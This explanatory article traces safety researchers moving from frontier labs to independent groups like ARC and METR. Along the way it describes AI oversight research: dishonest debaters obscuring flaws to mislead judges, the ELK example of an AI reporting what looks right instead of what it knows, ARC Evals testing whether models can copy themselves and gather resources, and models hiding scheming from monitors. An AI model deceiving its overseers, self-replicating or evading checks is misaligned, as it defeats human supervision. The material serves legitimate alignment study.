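# AI safety researchers who leave frontier labs for independent alignment organizations

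## Lab safety teams, independent organizations and movement between them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each employs people to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and each has hired some of them from nonprofits and universities. Since 2021 a smaller number of people have moved in the opposite direction. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hired researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

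Someone who has worked inside a lab knows how the company prepares a model for release and whom to call there with a question. They have also spent years among colleagues who believe that a dangerous technology is made safe by building it carefully, and they may still believe this after leaving. Their experience could therefore strengthen an independent organization, bring the labs' way of thinking into it, or both.

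### Inside a lab and outside it

Lab safety teams work mostly on their employer's models. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is for people who want to run machine learning experiments to "understand and steer the behavior of powerful AI systems". Much of this work consists of evaluations, tests of what a model can do or tends to do, which labs often run before a release. Teams also study scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided, such as having two models debate before a judge. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, did both kinds of work at OpenAI. According to her METR staff biography, *Beth Barnes*, she assessed scalable oversight techniques and examined code models for misalignment before their release. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to align AI smarter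 than humans, and dissolved it in May 2024.

Governance staff help write the company's safety framework, a published policy that links measured model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Governance staff also work on what the company should tell governments.

An independent organization is a nonprofit that no AI developer owns or controls, though it may still depend on developers in other ways. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. But the companies do give it access to their models and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for. Whether an organization in that position can risk displeasing the companies that supply it has to be checked case by case.

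The main thing a nonprofit lacks is access to models. Lab researchers can study a model before its public release, while outsiders get only the access companies grant. METR used to describe its early testing for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and wrote that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, read the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review non-public evidence. The companies kept a say over which of that evidence METR could publish. Embedded assessment goes further by having outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

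Independent organizations also have less computing power than frontier labs. METR can use free tokens to run other organizations' models, but not to train a frontier model of its own and see how training shapes behavior.

METR advertises salaries close to Anthropic's. Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year for the alignment post above in March 2026. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000, and its *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". The remaining difference is equity, since a nonprofit has no shares to offer. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, a report on the hiring battles of June 2026, pointed to the coming stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI as a financial draw. METR's salaries are a poor guide to what a group of four people can afford.

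In exchange, a nonprofit researcher can choose the topic, publish an awkward result and criticize a company by name. METR says its independent funding lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising. A lab employee can argue for a topic, but the company decides whether to pursue it.

### Which moves count

Return flow means the movement of people from safety or governance work at a frontier lab to an independent organization, whether or not they had worked at one before. It includes people who went from a nonprofit to OpenAI and back, as well as people who first worked at a nonprofit after leaving OpenAI.

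CNN (2026) described a wave of departures that February, including that of the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who warned on leaving that "the world is in peril". Fortune (2024) had reported a similar exodus among OpenAI staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), and a former employee complained there that such staff were "increasingly marginalized". Departures like these count as return flow to independent organizations only if the person joins a nonprofit, and many leavers go to a rival lab or a startup, or do something else.

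Governance staff count, because they bring a company's positions on regulation and disclosure with them, just as researchers bring its methods. Moves into government are harder to classify. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests and researches advanced AI. Joining it is not return flow, because it is part of a state, but moving from there to a nonprofit is. Geoffrey Irving took that route, going from Google DeepMind to UK AISI and then to the nonprofit Resolution. Including people like Irving makes it harder to attribute any change in their views to the lab, because government may have influenced them as much.

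Some people who move to independent organizations worked at a lab but not on safety or governance. The Org's career profile *Tom Cunningham* lists Cunningham as a data scientist at OpenAI from December 2023 to November 2025 and a researcher at METR since October 2025. On a strict reading, Cunningham falls outside the definition, but presumably learned much about OpenAI in those two years that METR would like to know.

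### How many people have moved

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety researchers who leave frontier labs for independent alignment organizations. The public tallies track famous researchers moving between companies. Keenable's *DeepMind bled in June, OpenAI in August* (2026), compiled by software from public web pages, found 20 moves by 19 people among eight frontier labs between January 1 and September 1, 2026. It covers only moves between labs, so it would omit someone who left Anthropic for METR.

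Surveys of fellowship alumni look more promising, because many people enter the field through fellowships. MATS, the largest of these research training programs, had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, and that another 4.5% or so (around 30 people) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay produced these figures quickly, using AI tools and a lot of eyeballing, and asked readers to treat them as directional. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, treats the 80% figure with the same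 caution.

A bigger problem is that these figures show where people work at one point in time, without their earlier jobs. In Clay's percentages, someone who joined METR after three years at OpenAI is indistinguishable from someone who joined straight from a fellowship. An analysis by MATS (2026) of its own 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 replies, has the same problem. It also lists 100% of respondents in one cohort under AI safety organizations and 80% under frontier labs, so the categories either overlap or contain an error. Neither dataset can be used to measure the return flow without going back to the individual careers.

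Staff lists could in principle show how many researchers have made this move. METR's page named 27 technical staff in November 2026 but not their previous employers, so a count would require looking up each person. Christiano and Barnes left OpenAI and led ARC and METR, respectively. Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell went from OpenAI's governance side to the AI Futures Project, AVERI and Eleos, respectively. Irving went into government before moving to Resolution, and Joe Benton and Josh Engels joined METR from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, respectively. That makes at least eight people in under six years, and the true figure must be higher because junior staff seldom announce where they are going.

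Whether eight is a lot depends on the size of the teams, which is disputed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research. It put 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, compared with 31 at METR and 4 at ARC. Commenters thought the lab numbers were too low, and the author conceded that they might be. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the tally as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four labs, including about 200 at OpenAI. The two OpenAI figures cannot describe the same group, since the lower one covers only full-time technical research and Olson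 left "safety" undefined. Because the estimates of team size differ so much, nobody can say what share of lab safety staff leave for nonprofits.

The effect on the organizations that researchers join is easier to judge. Two experienced researchers would be a noticeable addition to METR and would increase ARC's size by half. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also finds that junior researchers are plentiful while senior ones who can supervise them are scarce, and researchers who leave labs are often senior. But the pull toward the labs is still strong. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling.

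### What a leaver carries

A leaver can bring know-how, reputation, contacts, obligations and assumptions.

Know-how includes more than what is in papers. Axios, writing about moves between labs, observed that the most coveted researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments. For a nonprofit that evaluates companies, a more modest benefit is knowing what records a company is likely to keep and therefore what to ask for. This kind of knowledge becomes outdated, though. Someone who left OpenAI in 2021 learned on models that have little in common with those of 2026.

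Reputation helps former lab researchers gain access to donors, officials and journalists, who often can judge a résumé but not the research. Contacts help these researchers work with the labs. METR dates its first independent safety evaluations to 2022, when it worked informally with Anthropic and OpenAI. Informal arrangements generally depend on trust between the people involved, and METR's founder had worked at OpenAI. This suggests that contacts helped, but the companies may have had their own reasons to agree.

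Obligations and financial ties can still limit what researchers say after they leave a lab. An exit agreement, signed on leaving a company, may restrict what a person says about it afterwards. Leavers who have not sold all their equity also lose money if their criticism hurts the company. Some obligations begin only after the move. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, for matters that include non-public access and relationships with labs. A researcher who leaves Anthropic to speak freely may therefore also have to keep secrets at an evaluator with good access.

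### Four lab assumptions

Assumptions are the hardest of these to see. Four premises, the lab assumptions, are common in lab safety work. Each is reasonable and also makes a lab look like the right place to work.

One argument for joining a frontier lab is that superhuman AI is coming soon, whoever builds it. Axios reported that many AI developers believe AGI is near, and that many in the industry expect models to begin improving on their own soon. The "whoever builds it" part matters most for a career decision, because if one company's restraint would change nothing, a careful person may as well join the company. In 2024 Fortune listed Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who thought AGI was decades away. Progress since then has fit the labs' forecast much better. METR used to include finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably do one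 day, but has since removed it from the list because AI systems now do it. Fast progress is not evidence, however, that AI would have advanced just as fast without the labs.

One view is that experiments on current models are what count. The work described in Anthropic's advertisement, building and running experiments, fits this view. The opposing view is that a far more capable system may behave in ways that no present model does, so someone has to work on theory before such a system exists. ARC does this kind of theoretical research. Kidd is fairly encouraged by how well today's models grasp human values, but allowed that this could be a calm period before a radical change in how AI systems process information.

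One view is that important work needs frontier access. An older Anthropic job posting, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, says that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science". If this view is right, a small nonprofit should either gain access to the labs or pick another problem. But if it holds only for some topics, a nonprofit that organizes itself around access may be passing over work it could do better alone.

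Safety frameworks are based on the premise that progress needs the companies' cooperation, because each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Someone who rejected this premise would put their effort into legislation or public pressure and worry less about staying on good terms with the labs.

### Telling strength from inheritance

Any of three signs suggests that lab experience made an organization stronger: it gained access that outsiders did not have before, it did work that a lab would not do, or labs or governments used its results. An example of the third is METR's October 2025 review of the methodology behind OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, which presents METR's recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up to them.

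An agenda, methodology or policy position suggests an imported assumption when it matches the former employer's and the researcher gives no independent argument for it. The lack of an argument matters because people can leave a lab and still think it was right about something. If they give reasons that would persuade someone who never worked there, the match doesn't count against them.

Both sets of signs are easy to misread. Access is a strength, but an organization that treats it as the main goal may have adopted the assumption that important work requires it. So it matters what the organization published after getting access, and whether the company would have published it anyway.

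A nonprofit's assumptions can also match a lab's without anyone having moved between them. According to Kidd, the strategy that gets most of the field's money and people is to build an AI system good enough to speed up alignment research. Kidd traced the term for this strategy, "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), to Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment at OpenAI and then went to Anthropic, but a nonprofit could pick up the strategy from a blog post. Sometimes nonprofits influence the labs. METR prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers adopted policies built on it. Some people also joined a lab because they already shared its assumptions, so they did not acquire them there. A person's writing from before the job is better evidence of this than their writing after leaving. Testimony such as Irving's account of his own blind spots also helps,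 where it exists.

Organizations whose founders did not come from labs offer a rough comparison. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* traces Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and Timaeus, which studies what happens inside them (interpretability), to a fellowship rather than a lab. If groups like these get similar access and choose similar agendas to those founded by former OpenAI researchers, a founder's years at OpenAI matter less to both than they seem to.

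## The Alignment Research Center and METR: OpenAI researchers who left before 2024

ARC started with one person, Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He left at the end of January 2021 and announced ARC that April. He wanted to concentrate on theory and hoped that the leading labs would later adopt the results.

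Beth Barnes was a research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, before she joined OpenAI. She was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed her for a podcast on alignment research. According to Wikipedia, she left in 2022, when she formed ARC Evals, a group inside ARC that tested AI models and later became METR. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI in 2023 and joined ARC to do theoretical research.

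Barnes and Hilton do not seem to have published full accounts of why they left. But ARC Evals argued on its first website that outsiders should have a role because, if an AI brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". The group declined to argue for faster or slower AI progress, and was exploring safety standards that would depend on companies adopting them voluntarily.

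### Debates about melting ice

Christiano and Barnes took an unsolved problem with them from OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in short, alternating statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Over many rounds of training, the model learns whatever wins debates. The hope is that honesty wins, because an opponent that knows as much as the liar can point out the lie.

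In the podcast interview, Barnes illustrated this with a question about where to go on holiday. One copy suggests a destination, and the other objects that the passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that an expedited passport costs less than the flight to the alternative. The judge only has to check the point that decides the disagreement, not every flight and visa rule.

Models in 2019 were too weak for serious debates, so OpenAI had people play the models' part. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described experiments from the second half of that year in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, with one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and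 the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. It chose this target over the easier one of beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because a method for supervising very capable AI should give honesty a large and systematic advantage. In the early debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question were unreliable.

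The team found remedies for some of the dishonest debaters' tricks. In free-form text, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points, so the team made the debaters pick one disputed claim and spend the next round only on that. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity, for example by using "the iceberg" to include the air bubble in one part of the argument and exclude it in another. The team countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about the later argument, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. Because people can't be copied, one version of the game used teams of two.

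A debater could also stall by steering every round toward some pointless question. To discourage this, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will regain the points on reaching it, while a dishonest one facing a sound argument keeps losing points.

### A flaw that neither side can find

All of these remedies assume that the honest debater knows where the mistake is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that neither side knew where the mistake was. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no fix for it.

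Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number made by multiplying two very large primes. An honest debater can show that the number has factors by running a standard test for primes and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One of the claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could reliably answer that question could ask it again with a new X, halving the range each time, and find a factor after about a thousand halvings. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

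Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, the debater picks a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater asserts it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true when the answer is wrong is 1 in 1,024. The argument for a wrong answer therefore almost certainly includes a false premise by then, and the debater doesn't need to know which one it is.

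This defeats debate because the judge usually can't tell a long dishonest argument from a long honest one. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that nobody can point to. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If an opponent insists that an honest argument of the same length contains a flaw, the judge checks 10 steps and again finds nothing wrong. Accepting every argument that nobody can refute would let long false ones through, and rejecting all long arguments would exclude true answers that take a lot of explaining. Checking all 1,000 steps would work, but then the debate would save no effort.

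Judges also couldn't just learn to distrust complicated arguments, because the honest ones were complicated too. Barnes and Christiano partially mapped two honest physics arguments and found around 20 to 30 claims in each after expanding less than half of the structure. To side with the honest debater at the end, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single point, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

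The problem also undercut the theory behind debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extended this to a larger class, NEXP. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic limits, a judge can only trust answers in a much smaller class called MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check.

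The experiments established this less firmly than its later reputation might suggest. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the effect. They had built some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practiced debater could make more. Irving and others had raised the theoretical worry years earlier, and Barnes and Christiano added the point that people could exploit it in ordinary language.

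Debate did better in later experiments. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, described hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges did significantly better than when a single adviser tried to persuade them. But Barnes's team had also tried questions about a text, and moved on to physics because it forces the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts. A good result on stories is therefore weak evidence about how well debate handles obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later theoretical treatment, explains that natural ways of breaking a hard problem into simpler ones still have the same difficulty.

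### From debate to ARC's theory

Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that would reveal anything a model knows. Debate can at best reveal what a model knows through explicit reasoning, but much of what a model knows consists of rules of thumb it kept because they worked throughout its training. A debater could defend such a rule only by going back through the training data, which no debater can do. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted a way to trust what models learn from data, and thought that theory or machine learning experiments would find one sooner than more debates between people.

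ARC chose the theoretical option. Its first big report, in 2021, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it believes instead of what a person would believe. The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI might know this, but if people reward it for answers that look right to them, it can score just as well by saying what someone watching the footage would say. Debate has the same weakness when the judge rewards an answer for being persuasive.

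ARC has since dropped most of the approaches in that report. It now works on what it calls heuristic explanations of how a neural network behaves. A mathematical proof about a large network would usually be impossibly long, and a single wrong step would invalidate it. A heuristic explanation aims only for a good estimate. Researchers start by assuming that different quantities are unrelated, then correct the estimate whenever they find a connection. Missing a connection makes the estimate worse but not necessarily worthless.

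ARC hopes to use such explanations to notice when a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. In the vault example, the camera usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If that explanation fails to account for the current picture, something is wrong, even if nobody can tell from the picture. ARC also hopes to estimate the chance of disastrous behavior too rare to turn up in testing. In an experiment on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain random sampling but did not beat a direct search for inputs that trigger the rare behavior.

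The practical return has been modest, but a member of ARC wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. David Matolcsi, who had worked there, published a series of posts on obstacles in its plans. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that nobody can explain everything a large model does, so any method must choose what to explain. Ordinary training makes a similar choice by favoring whatever improves performance. But a model's secret scheming might not affect its performance, and ARC's method would have to explain the scheming while ignoring countless other details that don't affect performance.

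ARC's agenda came out of OpenAI, but it does not follow the usual lab assumptions. Christiano and Barnes had run the experiments, gotten discouraging results and published them. ARC then spent years on theory that does not improve any product and may never work. A frontier lab seems unlikely to make that a priority, which is the best evidence in ARC's case that leaving made a difference.

### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

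Barnes's group at ARC tested the newest models in partnership with the companies that made them. Christiano advised the group, but it kept largely separate from the theorists. Chris Painter, who had argued in many of the OpenAI debates as a contractor, later ran METR's policy work and is now its president.

ARC Evals tested whether a model could replicate autonomously, which meant surviving on a cloud server, getting money and computing power, and using them to make more copies of itself. Researchers gave the model software that let it run code and control a web browser, and a task such as installing a language model on a server. They carried out each action the model proposed if it was safe and legal, and otherwise simulated the result. When the model emailed someone, a researcher received the email instead and replied. When the model got stuck, they made small changes to its instructions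 to see whether that was enough for it to continue.

METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (March 17, 2023) describes the group's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The group found that even the most capable public models could not complete fairly basic steps toward replication, but warned that its methods were not yet robust. It had good reason to be cautious, because it could not fine-tune the several early versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI supplied (train them further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released model could handle longer inputs, which may have helped with the kind of task ARC was testing.

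The terms of the work were also weak. ARC's nondisclosure agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. METR later insisted that it had not audited either model. However much old contacts helped ARC get access, a company that invites a friendly outsider to test its model on the company's terms gets some of the credit for outside scrutiny while taking little of the risk.

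The group became more independent over the following years. In the summer of 2023, *ARC Evals new report*, by Barnes, presented the group's first public report, on methods for testing whether models can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. METR dates its decision to split from ARC to September 19, 2023, and its new name to December 4. In January 2025 it argued that testing before public release does not adequately manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while the company is still using it internally. This argument went beyond the pre-release testing METR was known for and concerned a period when companies had given outsiders little access.

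METR also gave the field a measure that people outside it could understand. *The most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 podcast interview with Barnes, explains that models then had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert an hour. Seven months earlier the figure was about 30 minutes, and seven months before that it was 15. Models have since far exceeded an hour, but the measure is still used. It also helped that METR had no model of its own to sell.

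### The dispute over safety frameworks

METR's other main contribution was helping to design safety frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky recalled working with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. He was then a grantmaker and an adviser to ARC Evals, and now works at Anthropic. The basic commitment is that if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the required protections are ready, the company delays its development or release. Karnofsky hoped this would push companies to prepare protections early.

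METR published its description of responsible scaling policies on September 26, 2023. By February 2025 it listed eight companies with safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR's *Published company policies* cautions that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. METR also writes sample frameworks and offers to help companies with their own. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, described the policies as conditional red lines that companies draw for themselves.

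*Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice*, an early critique, argued that a company can only act on the risks it notices. A test may show that a model is dangerous, but with present understanding it can't show that a model is safe, and the critique expressed disappointment that ARC Evals had not said this far more loudly.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two of the company's reasons. Slowing down alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger costly protections or even a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the old commitments and that Anthropic had broken important promises. The second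 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed the threshold without them, but Mowshowitz wrote that under the third, Anthropic is willing to be the first to do so.

The change reopened the question of whether METR's project had been worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that the field had to choose in 2023 between telling governments that AI was advancing too fast and pushing for immediate rules, or seeking promises to act later if tests showed danger. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money went to the second plan, much of it to evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and considered this a huge waste. Conditional promises require very little of a company until the condition is met, and the company judges when that is. They were useful to Anthropic in the meantime.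 Habryka recalled its employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast.

Barnes replied on METR's behalf that it tries to keep the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. She said it does this by continually asking how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and by being an expert body with as few conflicts of interest as possible. It aims to be "boring and neutral" and to explain rather than persuade. She thought this had always been the aim, but said she might be misremembering and may once have emphasized conditional commitments more.

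She also denied that METR had drained the field of technical talent. She said only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical safety before they joined. Another commenter listed more than a dozen who had been around AI safety for years, and Barnes admitted that her original wording overstated the point. But she could name about 30 people at Anthropic with that sort of background from memory. She seems to be right about technical researchers. Habryka replied that organizers and communicators are scarcer and matter more, and her figures do not settle that.

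A defender of the policies added that tests tied to protections had changed how companies behave, and that traces of the idea appear in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and in the European Union's code of practice. Attempts to slow AI down directly, the defender said, had achieved less. Habryka disagreed about which kind of law had more support, but he lowered his estimate of how much of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the policy, from most of it to between 15% and 20%.

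Habryka's claim that no company ever signed on to if-then commitments is too strong, since METR lists eight that did. But the third version of Anthropic's commitments is good evidence that they couldn't hold a company back when it mattered. Karnofsky's defense is that he always expected the commitments to work by leading to regulation, and that the earlier proposals included escape clauses, for which METR had suggested wording. If so, the plan depended on governments passing regulation before the companies changed their minds.

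The premise that progress needs the companies' cooperation is certainly there, and Barnes may have brought it with her from OpenAI. But the people who wrote these policies and the people meant to check them belonged to a small circle, which explains the premise at least as well. Its supporters also had an argument for it that would make sense to someone who had never worked at a lab: people who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Karnofsky, who shared the premise, had not been a lab researcher, though he had sat on OpenAI's board. He is also married to Anthropic's president, and a commenter complained that hardly anyone in the discussion had mentioned what he stood to gain from the company's stock market listing.

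### Going back

Some people in this circle have also moved more than once. Evan Hubinger, who commented on drafts of the obfuscated arguments work, left OpenAI in 2019 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment. He joined Anthropic in early 2023. He had nothing against MIRI and reported no particular change in his beliefs. After about three years at an institute that doesn't depend on frontier access, he still thought important work needed it. He said things were "heating up" and that being closer to current models would help with both theory and experiments. He joined even though, as he wrote, Anthropic's work on making models more capable was doing harm by increasing competition between labs.

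By 2026 Hubinger was at odds with critics in the dispute about safety frameworks. They quoted him as evidence that Anthropic had promised to pause under clear conditions, and he replied that they were mischaracterizing what he had said.

Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has worked there under two administrations on testing frontier models and reducing their risks. METR's page *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former adviser and board member with no current affiliation. MATS's fellowship profile *Paul Christiano* describes him as both ARC's executive director and an adviser to CAISI.

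On September 9, 2026, Christiano returned to OpenAI in a new role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit. According to OpenAI's announcement, he is a full member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

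After five years outside OpenAI, he may well be harder to impress than someone who never left, and on that committee he can question decisions that METR can only comment on. But the appointment also ties him to the company again. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself, as a government adviser, from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Evaluating frontier models was a large part of his work at CAISI, so the government loses some of the expertise that OpenAI gains. The conflict is milder at ARC, whose theorists do not judge OpenAI's models. ARC's founder now has a duty to the foundation that controls OpenAI, though OpenAI still doesn't own or control ARC itself.

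## Where OpenAI's Superalignment researchers went after May 2024

Christiano, Barnes and Hilton left OpenAI one at a time over about three years, but in 2024 the company lost the leaders of its Superalignment team and many of its other safety researchers within months. Of the 13 best-known people who left, six have a confirmed next employer, and four of those six went to Anthropic. The careers on record don't support the common belief that the end of the team sent a wave of researchers into nonprofits.

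### The plan and the promised computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the company's new team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way to control one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would not be enough, because people could not reliably judge the work of systems far more capable than themselves.

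The team planned to automate part of this research by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. To train this system, the team would have AI models help people judge other models' output and study how models generalize from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. It would then search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. As a final test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

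OpenAI assumed that superhuman AI would arrive soon and that researchers could study many alignment problems by experimenting on the models of 2023.

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team never learned what this meant. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have delivered very little by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule.

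OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, but about six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to that amount. The team had a much smaller share of the company's quarterly computing budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. In 2026 a New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarized, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI would have needed ten times as many chips as it had in July 2023 for 2% to equal the promised amount.

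In December 2023, the team published a paper describing experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### How the team ended

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing but soon said he regretted it. He never returned to work. According to Kahn's sources, his absence left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its computing power. Five of them said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis, and another said it had existed from the start.

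Some of the team may already have been estranged from the leadership by then. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* looked at an early copy of the staff letter demanding Altman's return, signed by 702 of the company's 770 employees. Leike and two other team members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, had not signed that copy. They may have signed a later version, which had 738 names.

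Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike explained his reasons in posts on May 17, which Quartz reported. He had gone to OpenAI expecting that nowhere else would be better for alignment research, and he left after a long disagreement with its leaders about priorities. He complained that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

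OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Anyone who went to a nonprofit therefore had to decide separately to leave OpenAI.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they wanted safety work to rely much more on testing the models then in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This assumes that experiments on current models are what count, though the team they had just disbanded had also planned to run many experiments.

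### Kokotajlo's estimate

Three months later, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16.

The estimate comes from his own count, which he gave in an interview four months after quitting. He had worked in OpenAI's governance division and still had friends doing safety work there, so he was well placed to make it. But the article names only some of the people who left and none of those who stayed, so an outsider can't check the figure. OpenAI responded by praising its safety record and gave no figure of its own.

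Kokotajlo was also counting a different group from the Superalignment team, which alone still had about 25 people in May. Either many people left over the summer, or Kokotajlo defined safety work differently from Kahn's sources. The 2025 field survey's disputed count of 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI is close to his.

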